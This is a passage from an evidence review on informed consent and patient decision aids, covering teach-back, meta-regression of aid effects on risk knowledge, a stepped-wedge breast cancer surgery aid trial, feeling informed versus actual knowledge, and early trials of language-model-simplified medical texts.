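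Correcting mistakes seems to slow this loss. Festinger, Dugosh and colleagues (2010), in *Corrected feedback*, randomized 135 offenders with substance-use problems who had consented to a study. Everyone took a quiz on the consent information after two weeks and then after one, two and three months. Only one group heard the right answers to the questions they had missed, and that group remembered significantly more about the study's procedures, protections, risks and benefits. Both groups took the same number of quizzes, so practice at recall can't explain the difference. The trials of teach-back didn't separate the effect of correction from the effect of practice.

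Evidence on how long the benefit of teach-back lasts is less consistent. Yen and Leasure (2019), in *Use and Effectiveness of the Teach-Back Method in Patient Education*, reviewed 13 studies that measured knowledge. Most participants knew more after teach-back, but there was limited evidence that they retained what they had learned.

Two diabetes studies in the review had conflicting results on whether the advantage of teach-back lasts. In the study by Kandula and colleagues, people used teach-back to go over questions they had missed, which is close to teach-to-goal, but the advantage had disappeared after two weeks. Swavely and colleagues found that patients who had teach-back as part of a 13-hour program still knew more after three months than those who took the program without it. Yen and Leasure caution that the programs themselves may explain the conflict.

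### Whether people understood or learned the answers

Sudore and colleagues concluded that people needed little extra teaching to reach complete comprehension. About 72% of those who had missed something the first time understood everything after one more round. In the jail study, 57 of the 70 people who failed the first attempt passed on the second. These results fit the idea that most errors were small misunderstandings that a short explanation could clear up.

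But people would improve just as quickly if they were only learning the answers. On a true-or-false quiz, anyone told that "true" was wrong knows to answer "false" next time. Chaisson and colleagues acknowledge that people can pass such a quiz by guessing or by repeating what they have heard. They think asking people to explain the study in their own words is more revealing.

Some evidence suggests that people who pass only after a failed attempt are less well informed than those who pass the first time. In Botswana, people recorded as failing at first had about 60% lower odds of passing the second quiz than those who had passed straight away. On the fourth quiz, their odds were still about half as high. Less schooling or weaker reading could explain part of this difference.

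People also forget things they once understood, so forgetting an answer doesn't show that someone had only memorized it. A better test is to ask about the same fact in a new way. People who understand it should still answer correctly, but memorizing the original answer often won't be enough.

The mistranslated question was an accidental test of this kind because it reversed a statement about the liver. Of those who saw the accurate statement in English, 81% correctly accepted it, but only 45% of those who saw the reversed one in Setswana correctly rejected it. People chose which language to use, so the two groups weren't strictly comparable. But they did about equally well on the questions about nausea and blood tests, so a general difference in ability probably doesn't explain the 36-point gap. Some of the 81% probably also agreed because the statement sounded familiar.

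Watching what people do is another way to avoid rewarding memorized answers. Yen and Leasure describe a study by Press and colleagues in which asthma patients who learned to use inhalers with teach-back, repeating the instructions, misused them less than patients who received one set of spoken and written instructions. As with the parents who measured out medicine at home, this is stronger evidence than a higher quiz score. But the teach-back group also had more instruction, and using an inhaler correctly differs from understanding a choice.

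A randomized trial in Swiss prisons should provide a fairer test of teach-to-goal for consent. According to MedPath's *Testing a New Method to Improve Informed Consent in Prison Research*, the researchers planned to assign 100 men to ordinary consent or a modified teach-to-goal process. Each man in the teach-to-goal group would describe the research in his own words, and a team member would correct him until he had it fully right. Both groups would then answer 20 true-or-false questions, so the final test would take a different form from the teaching.

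The main outcome is the share of men who get all 20 questions right. Someone with a 95% chance of getting each question right would manage this only 36% of the time, so the researchers will also compare average scores, which should make a modest benefit easier to detect. The planned completion date was September 30, 2026, according to Tundra Space's page of the same title.

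## Where the gains level off

On average, people who have used a decision aid still get about three in ten knowledge questions wrong, and nearly half still have an inaccurate idea of the risks. Results in individual trials were well above or below these averages. Comparing the trials shows where improvement slows and offers some clues about why.

### Seventeen trials with different starting points

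*Factors explaining the heterogeneity of effects of patient decision aids on knowledge* (Gentles, Stacey and colleagues, 2013) examined why aids improved risk perception much more in some trials than in others. Of the 86 trials in the 2011 edition of the Cochrane review, 14 had usable results on this outcome, and the researchers obtained unpublished data for three more. In all 17, more people gave accurate answers with an aid than without one. The pooled risk ratio was 1.80, but the ratios in individual trials ranged from 1.12 to 5.28.

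Gentles and colleagues tested only three possible reasons: what the comparison group received, how well the aid presented probabilities, and baseline knowledge. With so few trials, testing many more would probably have produced a false positive. They measured baseline knowledge by the share of the comparison group that answered accurately, since this shows roughly what the aid group would have known without the aid. The measure would be misleading if some comparison groups had learned the risks from their own materials. None of those materials gave probabilities, and groups that received more information did not score significantly better, although 17 trials could easily miss a difference.

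Baseline knowledge ranged from 8% to 77%, and risk ratios aren't comparable across baselines that different. If 77% of people already know the answer, the ratio can't exceed 1.3, but if only 8% do, it can reach 12.5. Gentles and colleagues therefore used odds, which have no upper limit. Odds are the number of people who are right divided by the number who are wrong. Going from 50% to 75% triples them (from 1 to 3), and so does going from 75% to 90% (from 3 to 9).

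They ran a meta-regression, plotting the logarithm of each trial's odds ratio against the logarithm of the comparison group's odds and fitting a line that gave more weight to the more precise trials. A slope of 0 would mean that aids multiply the odds by the same amount whatever people's baseline knowledge, while a slope of −1 would mean that everyone ends at the same level. The slope was −0.436 (p = 0.001), a little under halfway from 0 to −1, and baseline knowledge accounted for 52% of the variation in effect.

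This method can mislead because the comparison group's result is used to calculate both the baseline and the risk ratio. Suppose that in every trial the true share of people who are accurate is 30% without the aid and 60% with it. If by chance only 24% of the comparison group are accurate in one trial, the baseline looks low and the risk ratio rises from 2 to 2.5. If 36% are accurate in another, the baseline looks high and the ratio falls to 1.67. A graph of the ratio against the baseline for many such trials would slope downward even though baseline knowledge made no difference.

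To deal with this, Gentles and colleagues estimated how much chance error each comparison group's result contained and adjusted the slope for it. The slope became only slightly steeper, at −0.466. Removing this kind of error would normally make a slope shallower, and they don't explain why it didn't. The figure of 52% comes from the uncorrected analysis, so it is best reported as "about half".

The overlap doesn't automatically create a link. Gentles and colleagues cite an analysis of 115 meta-analyses of clinical trials that corrected for the same problem and found a link between the treatment effect and the comparison group's result in only 14% of them.

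### Where people ended up

Multiplying each trial's baseline by its risk ratio gives the share of people who were accurate after using the aid. The table shows this share for seven of the 17 trials. The last column shows the share that the corrected line predicts from the baseline alone.

| Accurate without the aid | Risk ratio | Accurate with the aid | Gain | Predicted level with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
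| 8% | 3.72 | 30% | 22 points | 40% |
| 10% | 5.28 | 53% | 43 points | 43% |
| 18% | 3.38 | 61% | 43 points | 52% |
| 30% | 1.37 | 41% | 11 points | 61% |
| 46% | 1.54 | 71% | 25 points | 69% |
| 66% | 1.12 | 74% | 8 points | 77% |
| 77% | 1.17 | 90% | 13 points | 82% |

The trial in the first row has the second-largest risk ratio of all 17, yet 70% of the people who used its aid still got the risks wrong. The trial in the last row has the second-smallest ratio, yet only 10% of the people who used its aid got them wrong. Ranking these aids by risk ratio gives nearly the opposite order from ranking them by how many people ended up informed.

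Across all 17 trials, the median rose from 32% without an aid to 65% with one. With an aid, twelve trials scored between 53% and 74%, and only two scored higher.

The fitted line also suggests roughly where gains would stop. It predicts that a group starting at 50% will reach 71%, while a group starting at 70% will reach only 79%. The predicted gain falls to zero at about 87%. That 87% is an extrapolation, since no trial started above 77%, and the table shows how far a single trial can fall from the line.

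Gentles and colleagues conclude that aids may be more effective in populations with lower knowledge, but a low baseline score can also mean that the question was hard. Suppose one researcher asks whether a risk is above or below 10 in 100, and another asks the same kind of patients to pick it from six narrow bands. The second group will score lower with and without the aid, although its members know just as much. Gentles and colleagues couldn't check for this because most of the trial reports didn't describe the questions. Their finding also comes from comparing trials, so it doesn't show that the least informed people within a trial learn the most.

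### What a better or longer aid adds

If flaws in the aids were limiting people's understanding, better aids should have larger effects. Gentles and colleagues tested this with the part of an IPDAS rating instrument that covers probabilities. Trained raters gave each aid 1 to 4 points on eight items, such as whether it stated a time period and whether it let readers compare risks across options. Aids with higher scores had larger effects (p = 0.037), and the score accounted for 28% of the variation.

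That link disappeared once baseline knowledge was included in the same analysis (p = 0.561), while baseline remained significant. Together, the two factors explained 54% of the variation, hardly more than baseline alone. They are hard to separate because researchers had tested all five of the best-rated aids where fewer than 30% of the comparison group were accurate, and all four of the worst-rated where more than half were. There are too few trials to conclude that quality is unimportant, but the 28% may mostly reflect where the good aids happened to be tested.

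Adding more information to a decision aid raises knowledge only slightly. Feldman-Stewart and colleagues report a pooled analysis of 14 trials in which detailed aids raised knowledge scores by 5 points more than simple ones (95% confidence interval 3 to 7). In the same edition of the Cochrane review, aids raised scores by 14 points over usual care. Even the 5 points may overstate the benefit of added detail, because some of the detailed aids had other extra features and a test may cover facts that only the detailed version contains. Average scores can also miss useful learning. In one later trial, a more detailed aid made no difference to overall knowledge, but it gave people a more accurate idea of the risks most important to the decision.

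Some details make understanding worse. In online trials in the United States and Norway, *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* tested ways of describing how certain a research result was. Adding the margin of error helped a minority of readers with the statistics but made the evidence seem more uncertain than it was.

Feldman-Stewart and colleagues give one example in which less information worked better, a trial of an aid for adults with little education, but the trial's own report doesn't support that description. In *A decision aid to support informed choices about bowel cancer screening*, Smith, Trevena and colleagues randomized 572 Australians aged 55 to 64 to the national screening program's booklet or a new aid. The aid had simpler language, less text than the version it was adapted from, and more pictures. But it ran to 33 pages,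 compared with the booklet's 20, and came with a DVD. It also showed deaths with and without screening among 1,000 people, while the booklet stated only that regular testing could cut the risk of dying from bowel cancer "by up to one third".

People who received the aid averaged 6.50 out of 12 on the knowledge test, compared with 4.10 in the booklet group. Almost all of the difference came from the questions about numbers, where the aid group scored 2.93 out of 8 and the booklet group scored 0.58. On the four points for basic ideas, such as the fact that screening sometimes misses cancers, both groups improved by about the same amount and ended near 3.5. The trial is therefore good evidence for giving numbers in a readable form, but it provides little evidence that leaving information out helps.

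### Facts and inferences

Most knowledge tests measure whether people can recognize or repeat facts from the material. A patient making a decision must also work out what those facts mean in her own case, and a consent study at a Toronto children's hospital suggests this can be much harder.

In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* (2025), Chan, Silberman and colleagues gave 99 caregivers and 76 young patients information about a research registry, either in a video or on a written form. Participants could rewind or reread it and ask questions. Immediately afterwards, they answered 12 true-or-false questions, 11 of them factual and one about whether they were eligible to take part.

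| | Video | Written form |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 90.8% | 89.3% |
| Eligibility question answered correctly | 35.2% | 35.6% |

The registry was for people with juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a joint disease that only 20 of the 76 patients had. To answer the last question correctly, respondents had to combine who the registry was for with the patient's diagnosis. About two-thirds got it wrong, and the format made no difference.

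Random guessing would have produced about 50%, so a lot of people must have had a reason to pick the wrong answer. They had just spent several minutes watching or reading about how to join the registry, which may well have suggested that they qualified. The question could also have been unclear. Parents may not have known whether "you" meant them or their child, and 16 of the patients didn't have a diagnosis yet.

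Chan and colleagues suggest that either questions requiring an inference are harder or both formats explained eligibility badly. A follow-up could distinguish between these explanations by first asking which illness people need to have to join. Someone who answered "juvenile idiopathic arthritis" and still thought that a child with lupus could join would have learned the fact without applying it. Because the study had only one question of this kind, it can't show how much worse people usually do on inferences than on facts. But it does show that someone can score 90% and still seriously misunderstand their own situation.

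### Tests that are too easy

Scores could stop rising for at least four reasons: people already score near the test's maximum, they forget what they learned, they lack background concepts, or they don't want or need the remaining facts.

Scores on the basic ideas in the bowel screening trial are an example of a test ceiling. Both groups scored nearly 90%, so even a much better aid could have shown little advantage.

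Bonner, Batcup and colleagues (2022) ran into the same problem in *The Impact of Health Literacy–Sensitive Design and Heart Age*. They randomized 859 Australians aged 45 to 74 to a standard decision aid on preventing heart disease, a simplified one, or ordinary information from a heart charity. All of them received an estimate of their five-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. Immediately afterwards, 85% to 89% of each group could say whether their risk was low, medium or high. About 84% of participants had a low risk, so anyone who assumed theirs was low would usually have been right.

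A difference appeared four weeks later. Among those who returned, 54% of the standard-aid group and 51% of the simplified-aid group still knew their category, versus 39% of the comparison group. The first test had been too easy to show any benefit from the aids.

But ceilings can't explain the typical result. The average score with a decision aid, 67.5%, is 20 points below clinicians' score on the breast cancer test, and the final levels of 30% and 41% in the table are far below any ceiling.

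### Forgetting

The same heart disease trial shows how quickly people forget exact numbers. After four weeks, no more than 10% of any group could state their percentage risk, although about half of those who had used an aid knew their risk category. In the bowel screening trial, interviewers telephoned people two weeks after posting the materials. Those who had received the aid scored 37% on numbers and nearly 90% on basic ideas. This fits fuzzy-trace theory, but some people may never have taken in the numbers, and with only one test, at two weeks, there is no way to separate that from forgetting.

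Forgetting over weeks can't explain most of the gap in the Cochrane average, because researchers usually tested people soon after they had used the aid. But people might forget details within minutes when an aid contains dozens of them. People in Toronto retained about 90% of the facts, which is evidence against this being a general limit. However, they were answering true-or-false questions, which are much easier to answer from memory than questions that ask for a number.

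If memory were the main limit, older people might gain less from decision aids. The review *Decision aids to help older people make health decisions* found an average gain of 6.5 points in five studies, roughly half the Cochrane estimate of 11.9. But its confidence interval, 0.76 to 12.25, includes the Cochrane estimate, and the studies differed in more than their participants' age.

Feldman-Stewart and colleagues point out that recall requires more than comprehension. A patient may follow an explanation perfectly, make a sensible choice and then fail a quiz. Researchers could measure how much forgetting lowers scores by letting half the participants keep the aid during the test. Any errors those participants still made would have to come from something other than memory.

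### Missing background

An explanation may also stop working when it relies on ideas the reader doesn't have. In the Botswana trial, for instance, about a third of participants thought they would know whether they were taking a placebo, even though the consent discussion had covered it.

Literacy and numeracy predict how much people know. The review *Addressing health literacy in patient decision aids* found that people with lower health literacy knew less in 14 of 16 studies. In a Dutch study of information about breast cancer treatment, *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70*, women with weaker information-processing skills had more trouble understanding side effects. Comprehension was similar whether the numbers came in well-organized text, a bar graph or an icon array. But a larger online trial with 2,178 adults, *Communication of information on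 benefits and harms of multiple competing medical interventions*, found that graphics combined with text worked better than a table of text alone. It also found that literacy and numeracy were important influences on how well people could take part in medical decisions.

People with the least education mostly don't gain least from decision aids, which suggests that missing background isn't what stops people from learning. Muscat, Smith and colleagues (2021), in an update also called *Addressing health literacy in patient decision aids*, pooled ten trials in which at least half the participants came from disadvantaged groups. They found an average gain of 14.65 points (interval 9.48 to 19.83), at least as large as the gain in the Cochrane review. Seven trials compared the effect on knowledge in disadvantaged people and others, and in most of them both groups gained. In one exception, white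 participants learned more from the aid than non-white participants. The US and Norwegian trials on uncertainty found no credible evidence that numeracy or education changed the effect of the wording.

So weak literacy seems to lower people's understanding at the start and finish more than it reduces how much they learn. The bowel screening trial also supports this. Its participants, who had little formal education, did well on the ideas of a missed cancer and a false alarm but did not know the figures.

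These results come from a small part of the evidence, since only 25 of the 213 trials that Muscat and colleagues screened addressed disadvantaged groups. Every aid they could obtain was harder to read than the eighth-grade level (about age 13) that the original IPDAS checklist recommended. *Prioritizing Equity in Design and Implementation of Consumer-Facing Digital Resources* describes the same weakness in online aids for preventing heart disease. Reading formulas disagree, though, and the bowel screening booklet scored grade 8.5 on the measure Muscat and colleagues used but grade 7 on the one its developers used.

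Hard text could therefore be keeping scores down in all groups. Bonner and colleagues tested this with a simplified aid that met the eighth-grade standard. People who used it were no more likely to know their risk category than people who used the standard aid, immediately or after four weeks. Only about a quarter of the participants had inadequate health literacy, so the trial may have missed a benefit for the people the simpler version was meant to help. A wider review of tools for disadvantaged patients, *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Patient Decision Aids* (2021), couldn't identify which features worked best.

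### Facts people don't want or need

Some people don't finish the material. In the bowel screening trial, 78% of those who received the aid said they had read the whole booklet, and 47% had watched the DVD. Some participants also received a list of questions to take to their doctor, but only one person used it. Unfinished material can explain only part of the gap, since most people said they had read the whole booklet.

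Timing may matter as well. About two-thirds of the people who eventually did the bowel test had done it before the interviewer rang. They had already made their decision, so they had little reason to keep the death rates in mind.

Patients also differ in what they want to know. Feldman-Stewart and colleagues describe men with early prostate cancer who worried about it spreading. Some cared about how likely it was to spread, and others cared about where, because they feared a tumor in the brain more than one elsewhere. A quiz that asks everyone about the likelihood will make some of these men look uninformed about information they did not want to use.

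The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect, because no trial described here had people name in advance the facts that mattered to them and then scored those facts separately. If this explanation is right, some low scores do no harm. Ruby, the woman in the breast cancer aid who lives 60 miles from the nearest cancer center, would lose points on a knowledge test if she forgot how often cancer returns after a lumpectomy. She could still reasonably choose mastectomy, as long as she knew that survival was the same either way.

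## Decision aids in ordinary clinics, and feeling informed without knowing more

In many trials, researchers hand out the decision aid and test people who have read it. In an ordinary clinic, busy staff have to remember to offer the aid, and patients have to find time to read it. An aid that adds 12 points to readers' knowledge scores will raise the average score among a clinic's patients by much less if half of them never see it.

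The Alliance for Clinical Trials in Oncology, a US research network, tested a web-based aid under these conditions for women choosing between mastectomy and breast-conserving surgery. *Impact of a web‐based breast cancer surgery decision aid on knowledge* (Schumacher, Hanlon and colleagues, 2026) reports how much the women knew and how well informed they felt. *Impact of a Web-Based Decision Aid on Socioeconomically Disadvantaged Patients’ Engagement* (Schumacher, Hanlon and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the trial's main outcome, which was how actively the women took part in the consultation.

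### Ten clinics that switched at different times

The trial ran from mid-2019 to December 2021 in ten surgical clinics with many disadvantaged patients. It used a stepped-wedge design: every clinic started with usual care and switched to offering the aid at a randomly chosen time. After the switch, staff were supposed to offer the aid to all new breast cancer patients, including those not in the study, and email them a link before they met the surgeon.

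Suppose clinic A starts using the aid in the second period and clinic B in the fifth. From the second period to the fourth, researchers can compare A's patients with B's, who don't get the aid yet. They can also compare each clinic's patients before and after the switch. The design suits a change in routine, because staff can't easily follow a new procedure for one patient and drop it for the next.

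Its weakness is that patients in the aid group tend to enroll later, so anything else that changes over time can look like an effect of the aid. In this trial, the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted enrollment in March 2020, and 91% of the women in the aid group joined after that, compared with 37% of those in usual care. Some clinics also contributed almost all their patients to one group. One in Wisconsin enrolled 57 women before its switch and four after, while one in New Mexico enrolled eight before and 57 after. The researchers adjusted for time, the pandemic, and differences between clinics and surgeons, but such adjustments make the estimates less precise.

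### Why only 44% of women opened the aid

The analysis included 573 women, 264 in usual care and 309 in the aid group. The table covers the aid group from the offer to the consultation.

| Stage | Women | Share of the aid group |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled after their clinic had switched | 309 | 100% |
| Said the clinic had offered them the aid | 198 | 64% |
| Agreed to have it sent | 186 | 60% |
| Opened it before seeing the surgeon | 136 | 44% |

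Of the 173 women who didn't open the aid, 111 reported no offer, 12 declined it and 50 received the link but didn't use it. Some of the 111 may have forgotten an offer made just after a cancer diagnosis. Still, more women seem to have missed the aid because clinics didn't offer it than because they declined or ignored it. If every woman had received an offer and responded as the 198 who reported one did, about 69% would have opened the aid.

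In the team's pilot study, more than 80% of patients had opened the aid. Schumacher and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the pandemic. Two of the investigators had planned to visit each clinic around the time of its switch to help staff fit the aid into their routine, but the pandemic ended the visits after four. Clinics also had less capacity then to take on anything new. This explanation is plausible, and one way to check it would be to compare uptake at the clinics they visited with uptake at the others, though with only ten clinics the result would be rough.

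The researchers chose these clinics because earlier work suggested that disadvantaged patients might benefit most from a decision aid. The clinics offered the aid about equally often to women of different races and levels of education. Among women who agreed to receive it, however, 77% of white patients opened it, compared with 50% of Black patients, and 89% of those with a graduate degree opened it, compared with 59% of those who had at most finished high school.

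Saucke, Jacobson and colleagues (2026), in *Providing information to prepare breast cancer patients for their surgical consultation*, looked at why women in the trial hadn't opened the link. Among 52 of them, 38% reported practical problems, such as a website fault or an email that didn't arrive, and 31% had been too busy or had forgotten.

Interviews with 22 women, chosen partly because they had been among the least engaged in their consultations, revealed other reasons. Some wanted to hear everything from the surgeon first. Others were afraid of what they would read, and several later regretted not having looked.

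Some patients assumed they already knew enough because a friend or relative had had breast cancer. One woman felt sufficiently informed by what she knew from two acquaintances, so she skipped the website that would have told her cancer could be removed without a mastectomy. She learned this only when the surgeon told her.

Saucke and colleagues propose resending the link after 48 hours and again the day before the visit, with a message that most patients find the material less frightening than they expected. Another Alliance trial, described in the protocol *Improving patient-centered communication in breast cancer*, combines a different aid with an optional emotional support module. It also gives clinicians a dashboard that summarizes each patient's needs.

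### What the women knew after the consultation

After seeing the surgeon, 507 of the women completed a five-question quiz. The average score was 69.6% in the aid group and 66.1% in the usual-care group. After adjustment, the aid group scored 2.7 points higher (95% confidence interval −5.6 to 11.0).

That interval is too wide to show that the aid made no difference. In an ordinary trial with the same number of patients and the same spread of scores, the interval around the raw difference of 3.5 points would have run from roughly −0.3 to 7.3. Random differences between clinics and the adjustment for time made the actual interval more than twice as wide.

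Low uptake could account for the small difference. In the pilot, women with the aid answered 80% of the questions correctly, and women given links to standard cancer websites answered 66%, according to The ASCO Post's *Decision aid improves breast cancer patients knowledge of surgical options*. About 85% of the pilot's aid group opened it, so if the whole gain came from them, they gained about 16 points on average. With 44% opening it, the same gain per reader would raise a group's average by about 7 points, which is well within the interval.

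The timing of the quiz may have mattered too. Women in the pilot took it just before their visit, while those in the main trial typically took it about six days afterwards, when everyone had heard the surgeon's explanation. Also, 58% of the women in usual care had read some kind of information on their own before the visit.

Trials with larger effects mostly tested people who had opened the aid. Schumacher and colleagues cite a study by Belkora and colleagues that tested only women who read the aid, and their scores rose from 51% before reading to 74% after. *Improving breast cancer surgical treatment decision making* (Hawley, Li and colleagues, 2018) compared an interactive website with a static one in a randomized trial of 537 patients, who joined only after logging in. In the interactive group, 60.7% scored above 80% on the knowledge test, compared with 42.5% in the static group. The interactive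 and static groups had similar shares of patients whose treatment fitted their values (78.6% and 81.4%), so the gain in what the researchers called high-quality decisions came from knowledge.

Such trials show what an aid can do for people who read it. The Alliance trial is more relevant to a hospital manager because it shows what happened to a clinic's patients once the clinic adopted an aid. But other trials can turn out differently. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of the Implementation of BREASTChoice* (2025), patients who used an aid for breast reconstruction knew more, especially older and minority patients, but the aid made no difference to the other measures of decision quality.

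### How few women knew all five answers

Only 18.4% of women in the aid group answered all five questions correctly, compared with 15.4% in usual care, even though the aid group's average score was 69.6%. If each woman had a 69.6% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, about 16% would get all five right (0.696 to the fifth power). The real share was probably a little higher because women who knew one answer were more likely to know the others.

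So more than four in five women still missed at least one of five basic facts, even though they had been offered, or should have been offered, a well-made aid and had then talked to a surgeon. Which fact they missed matters more than how many they missed. Only 58.9% knew what effect waiting a few weeks to decide would have, and a woman who wrongly believes that a short delay is dangerous may rush her choice. The question about cancer returning in the breast was answered correctly by 50.9%, though some clinicians had also disagreed with the answer key on that question.

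On this five-question quiz, only a perfect score is above 80%, so the 18.4% can't be compared directly with the 60.7% in the trial by Hawley and colleagues unless their test also had five questions.

### Feeling better informed

Just before they met the surgeon, women rated how informed they felt on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 5.6 in the aid group and 4.8 in usual care. The adjusted difference was 1.36 points (interval 0.18 to 2.55), which is consistent with other trials, where people given decision aids also felt less uninformed.

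The difference remained when Schumacher and colleagues adjusted for whether women had read anything beforehand. An email from the clinic may reassure women even if they don't open it, or the adjustment may not have removed the effects of every change that came with the pandemic.

Women without a college degree scored about 6 points lower on the quiz than those with one, and Black women scored about 7 points lower than white women. Yet neither lower-scoring group rated itself as less informed, and Black women's ratings were, if anything, slightly higher.

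The researchers measured how informed women felt and how much they knew at different times, so the results don't show that the aid made women feel informed without teaching them anything. Women who had read the aid may have known more when they gave their ratings, and the surgeon may then have brought the others up to their level. A quiz in the waiting room, before the women saw the surgeon, would have shown whether the aid's readers knew more at that point.

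Schumacher and colleagues suggest that feeling informed could still help by giving patients the confidence to speak up. The trial's main results offer little support for this. Women's confidence in dealing with doctors was 0.8 points lower with the aid on a scale from 5 to 25 (interval −2.1 to 0.6), though most women already scored near the top. In recordings of the consultations, women asked a question, gave an opinion or expressed a worry about 23 times on average. After adjustment, women with the aid did so 2.5 more times, but the interval ran from 4.1 fewer to 9.2 more.

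### How well feeling informed predicts knowledge

Other researchers have asked people both how informed they felt and what they knew. *How does feeling informed relate to being informed?* (2010) reports a US telephone survey of 2,575 adults who had recently made a common medical decision. Of these, 36% gave themselves 10 out of 10 for being informed. Overall, respondents' knowledge scores had no relationship to whether they gave themselves a 10 (odds ratio 0.94, interval 0.63 to 1.42). The link may have been positive for surgery and negative for cancer screening, but neither result was statistically significant.

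People who trusted their doctor were more likely to feel extremely well informed. People with less education or lower incomes were also more likely to feel this way when the decision was about medication or screening. These ratings may therefore partly measure trust, which would also help explain why an email from a clinic could raise them. But some people had made their decision up to two years earlier, and they may have forgotten facts while remembering that they had felt well informed.

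The link was stronger in a Romanian survey from 2026, *Understanding Informed Consent*, in which 275 adults read an invented consent scenario online and answered questions straight away. On average, they scored 6.81 out of 8 and rated their understanding 4.22 out of 5. The correlation between score and rating was 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People who gave higher ratings therefore tended to score higher, but one person's rating is a poor guide to their score.

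The Romanian researchers' claim of an "illusion of knowing" goes further than their data. People scored about 85% and rated their own understanding near the top of the scale, so on average they were right to think they had understood. More troubling, scores did not differ between people who would sign the form, people who wouldn't and people who said it depended, so willingness to sign was no evidence of understanding in this study. That may not hold for patients, since most participants understood the form well and nobody faced a real procedure.

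*Perceived versus actual understanding of combination therapies and biomarker-driven treatment* (Fricke, Garau and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey that looked for specific gaps, with 1,446 responses from European cancer patients, survivors and carers. About 70% felt they had received enough information, and 46% said their oncologist had never mentioned combining treatments. About 26% said both. If the two answers were unrelated, about 32% would have said both, so people who felt informed were somewhat less likely to say that combinations had never been mentioned.

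The survey recorded what people remembered hearing and didn't test their knowledge. Combination treatment may never have been a sensible option for some of them, in which case they had missed nothing important. The survey's clearest finding is that, of 985 people, 195 could name a benefit of combination treatment but no harm, while only 55 could name a harm but no benefit. Someone in the larger group could easily feel informed, because they couldn't tell from what they knew that they were missing the harms.

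Psychologists have studied a related error, the illusion of explanatory depth. In experiments by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and locks, then lowered their ratings after trying to write out, step by step, how each one worked. The drop was much smaller for facts such as the names of capital cities, perhaps because people can easily tell whether a name comes to mind.

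This suggests that people will be most overconfident about how a treatment works or why one option carries more risk, and less so about a single number. Teach-back may therefore also have an advantage over a rating scale, because having to explain something can show the patient, as well as the clinician, that she hasn't understood it.

Feeling informed may be a better guide to actual knowledge once people have had a proper explanation. *An interactive, online decision aid assessing patient goals and preferences*, a pilot of an aid for heart valve disease, found no relationship at the start between how informed patients felt and how much they knew when tested. After patients had used the aid and talked to their doctor, the correlation was 0.51. With only about 22 patients, the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly 0.1 to 0.8.

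### How often clinicians check

*An evaluation of the process of informed consent* (O'Sullivan, Feeney and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 115 research staff in Ireland and the UK who seek consent, and 101 of them (88%) said they checked participants' understanding. Of those 101, 93 said they encouraged questions, 89 said they asked participants whether they had understood, and only 35 said they used teach-back. The most common methods therefore rely on the participant's own sense of having understood.

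Recordings show far less checking: O'Sullivan and colleagues cite an analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions in which staff didn't confirm understanding in nearly 83%. The recordings and the survey covered different staff at different times, and people who answer a survey about consent probably care about it more than most, so the two figures don't measure how much any individual overestimates their own checking.

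A 2019 study by Seely and colleagues found that hospital residents (doctors in training) thought they used teach-back 60% of the time but actually used it 2.5% of the time. After training, they used it 53% of the time. Training can evidently raise a low rate, although habits acquired in training can fade once nobody is watching.

*Informed Decision Making in Outpatient Practice*, by Braddock, Edwards and colleagues, analyzed recordings from 1993 of 1,057 visits to US surgeons and primary care doctors. The visits contained 3,552 everyday medical decisions. Doctors explained what was being decided in 71% of them and checked the patient's understanding in 1.5%, even though a question as weak as "Does that make sense to you?" counted as a check.

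The 1.5% figure covers routine blood tests, for which the researchers didn't think a check was necessary. The people coding the recordings also agreed poorly on what counted as a check, and practice may have changed since 1993. Still, checks would have to be many times more common to be a normal part of a visit.

### Time, staff and cost

In the Irish and UK survey, 40% of staff named lack of time as a difficulty in seeking consent, and a third had never been trained in it. The median length of their most recent consent discussion was 20 minutes. In most trials, teach-back added less than three minutes, so it would lengthen a typical discussion by perhaps a tenth. That extra time matters more in a clinic that is already running late than it does for a single patient, and the benefit is hard to see if the clinician believes the patient has understood.

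A decision aid takes little of the surgeon's time if patients read it at home. Schumacher and colleagues call the time needed to deliver theirs "nominal" but give no figure. Someone still has to identify each new patient in the short gap between diagnosis and consultation, telephone her, send the link and help if it doesn't work. Saucke and colleagues propose reminders, which would add to this work. A fair estimate would include the cost of staff time and divide the total by the number of patients who opened the aid. At 44% uptake, the cost per patient who opened it is more than twice what it would be if everyone did, assuming the clinic spends the same on every patient.

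## Trials in which software or a chatbot explains and tests

Software could do much of the work that decision aids and teach-back require of staff. Bickmore and colleagues ran an early trial in 2009, which Nishimura and colleagues reviewed. Healthy volunteers averaged 42% on a test after a computerized character explained a consent form to them, and 39% without the character. The trial had only 18 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Of the 13 later interactive programs that Glaser and colleagues counted, 11 improved understanding.

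A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes its own explanations and can answer questions nobody anticipated. It can also state something false or leave out a serious risk. Medicine is a good field in which to measure both the benefit and the errors, because clinicians usually know the right answers.

### Rewritten reports and consent forms

Four recent studies tested what people understood after reading a text rewritten by a language model. Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, randomized 576 patients at a German hospital to read one of five medical documents about other people's care, either as written by a doctor or as simplified by ChatGPT. Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT-4–Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes*,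 gave each participant four discharge notes, two in the original wording and two in plain language.

*Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (Bert, Rosset and colleagues, 2026) tested an invented letter, first on adults reached through social media and then on medical and nursing students. Only the fourth study, by Koç and colleagues in Turkey, seems to have tested patients about their own treatment. Carey reports in *ChatGPT-generated consent forms prove value* that these patients took the test on the day of their procedure.

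| Study | Who took the test | Text | Result with the model's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephan and colleagues | 439 patients, reading about someone else | Scan, surgery and pathology reports, discharge summary | 82.2% correct, compared with 62.2% |
| Kumar and colleagues | 553 patients, reading about someone else | Discharge notes | 1.2 points higher on four questions |
| Bert and colleagues, first study | 341 adults, imagining they were the patient | Invented discharge letter | Median of 4 out of 5, compared with 2 |
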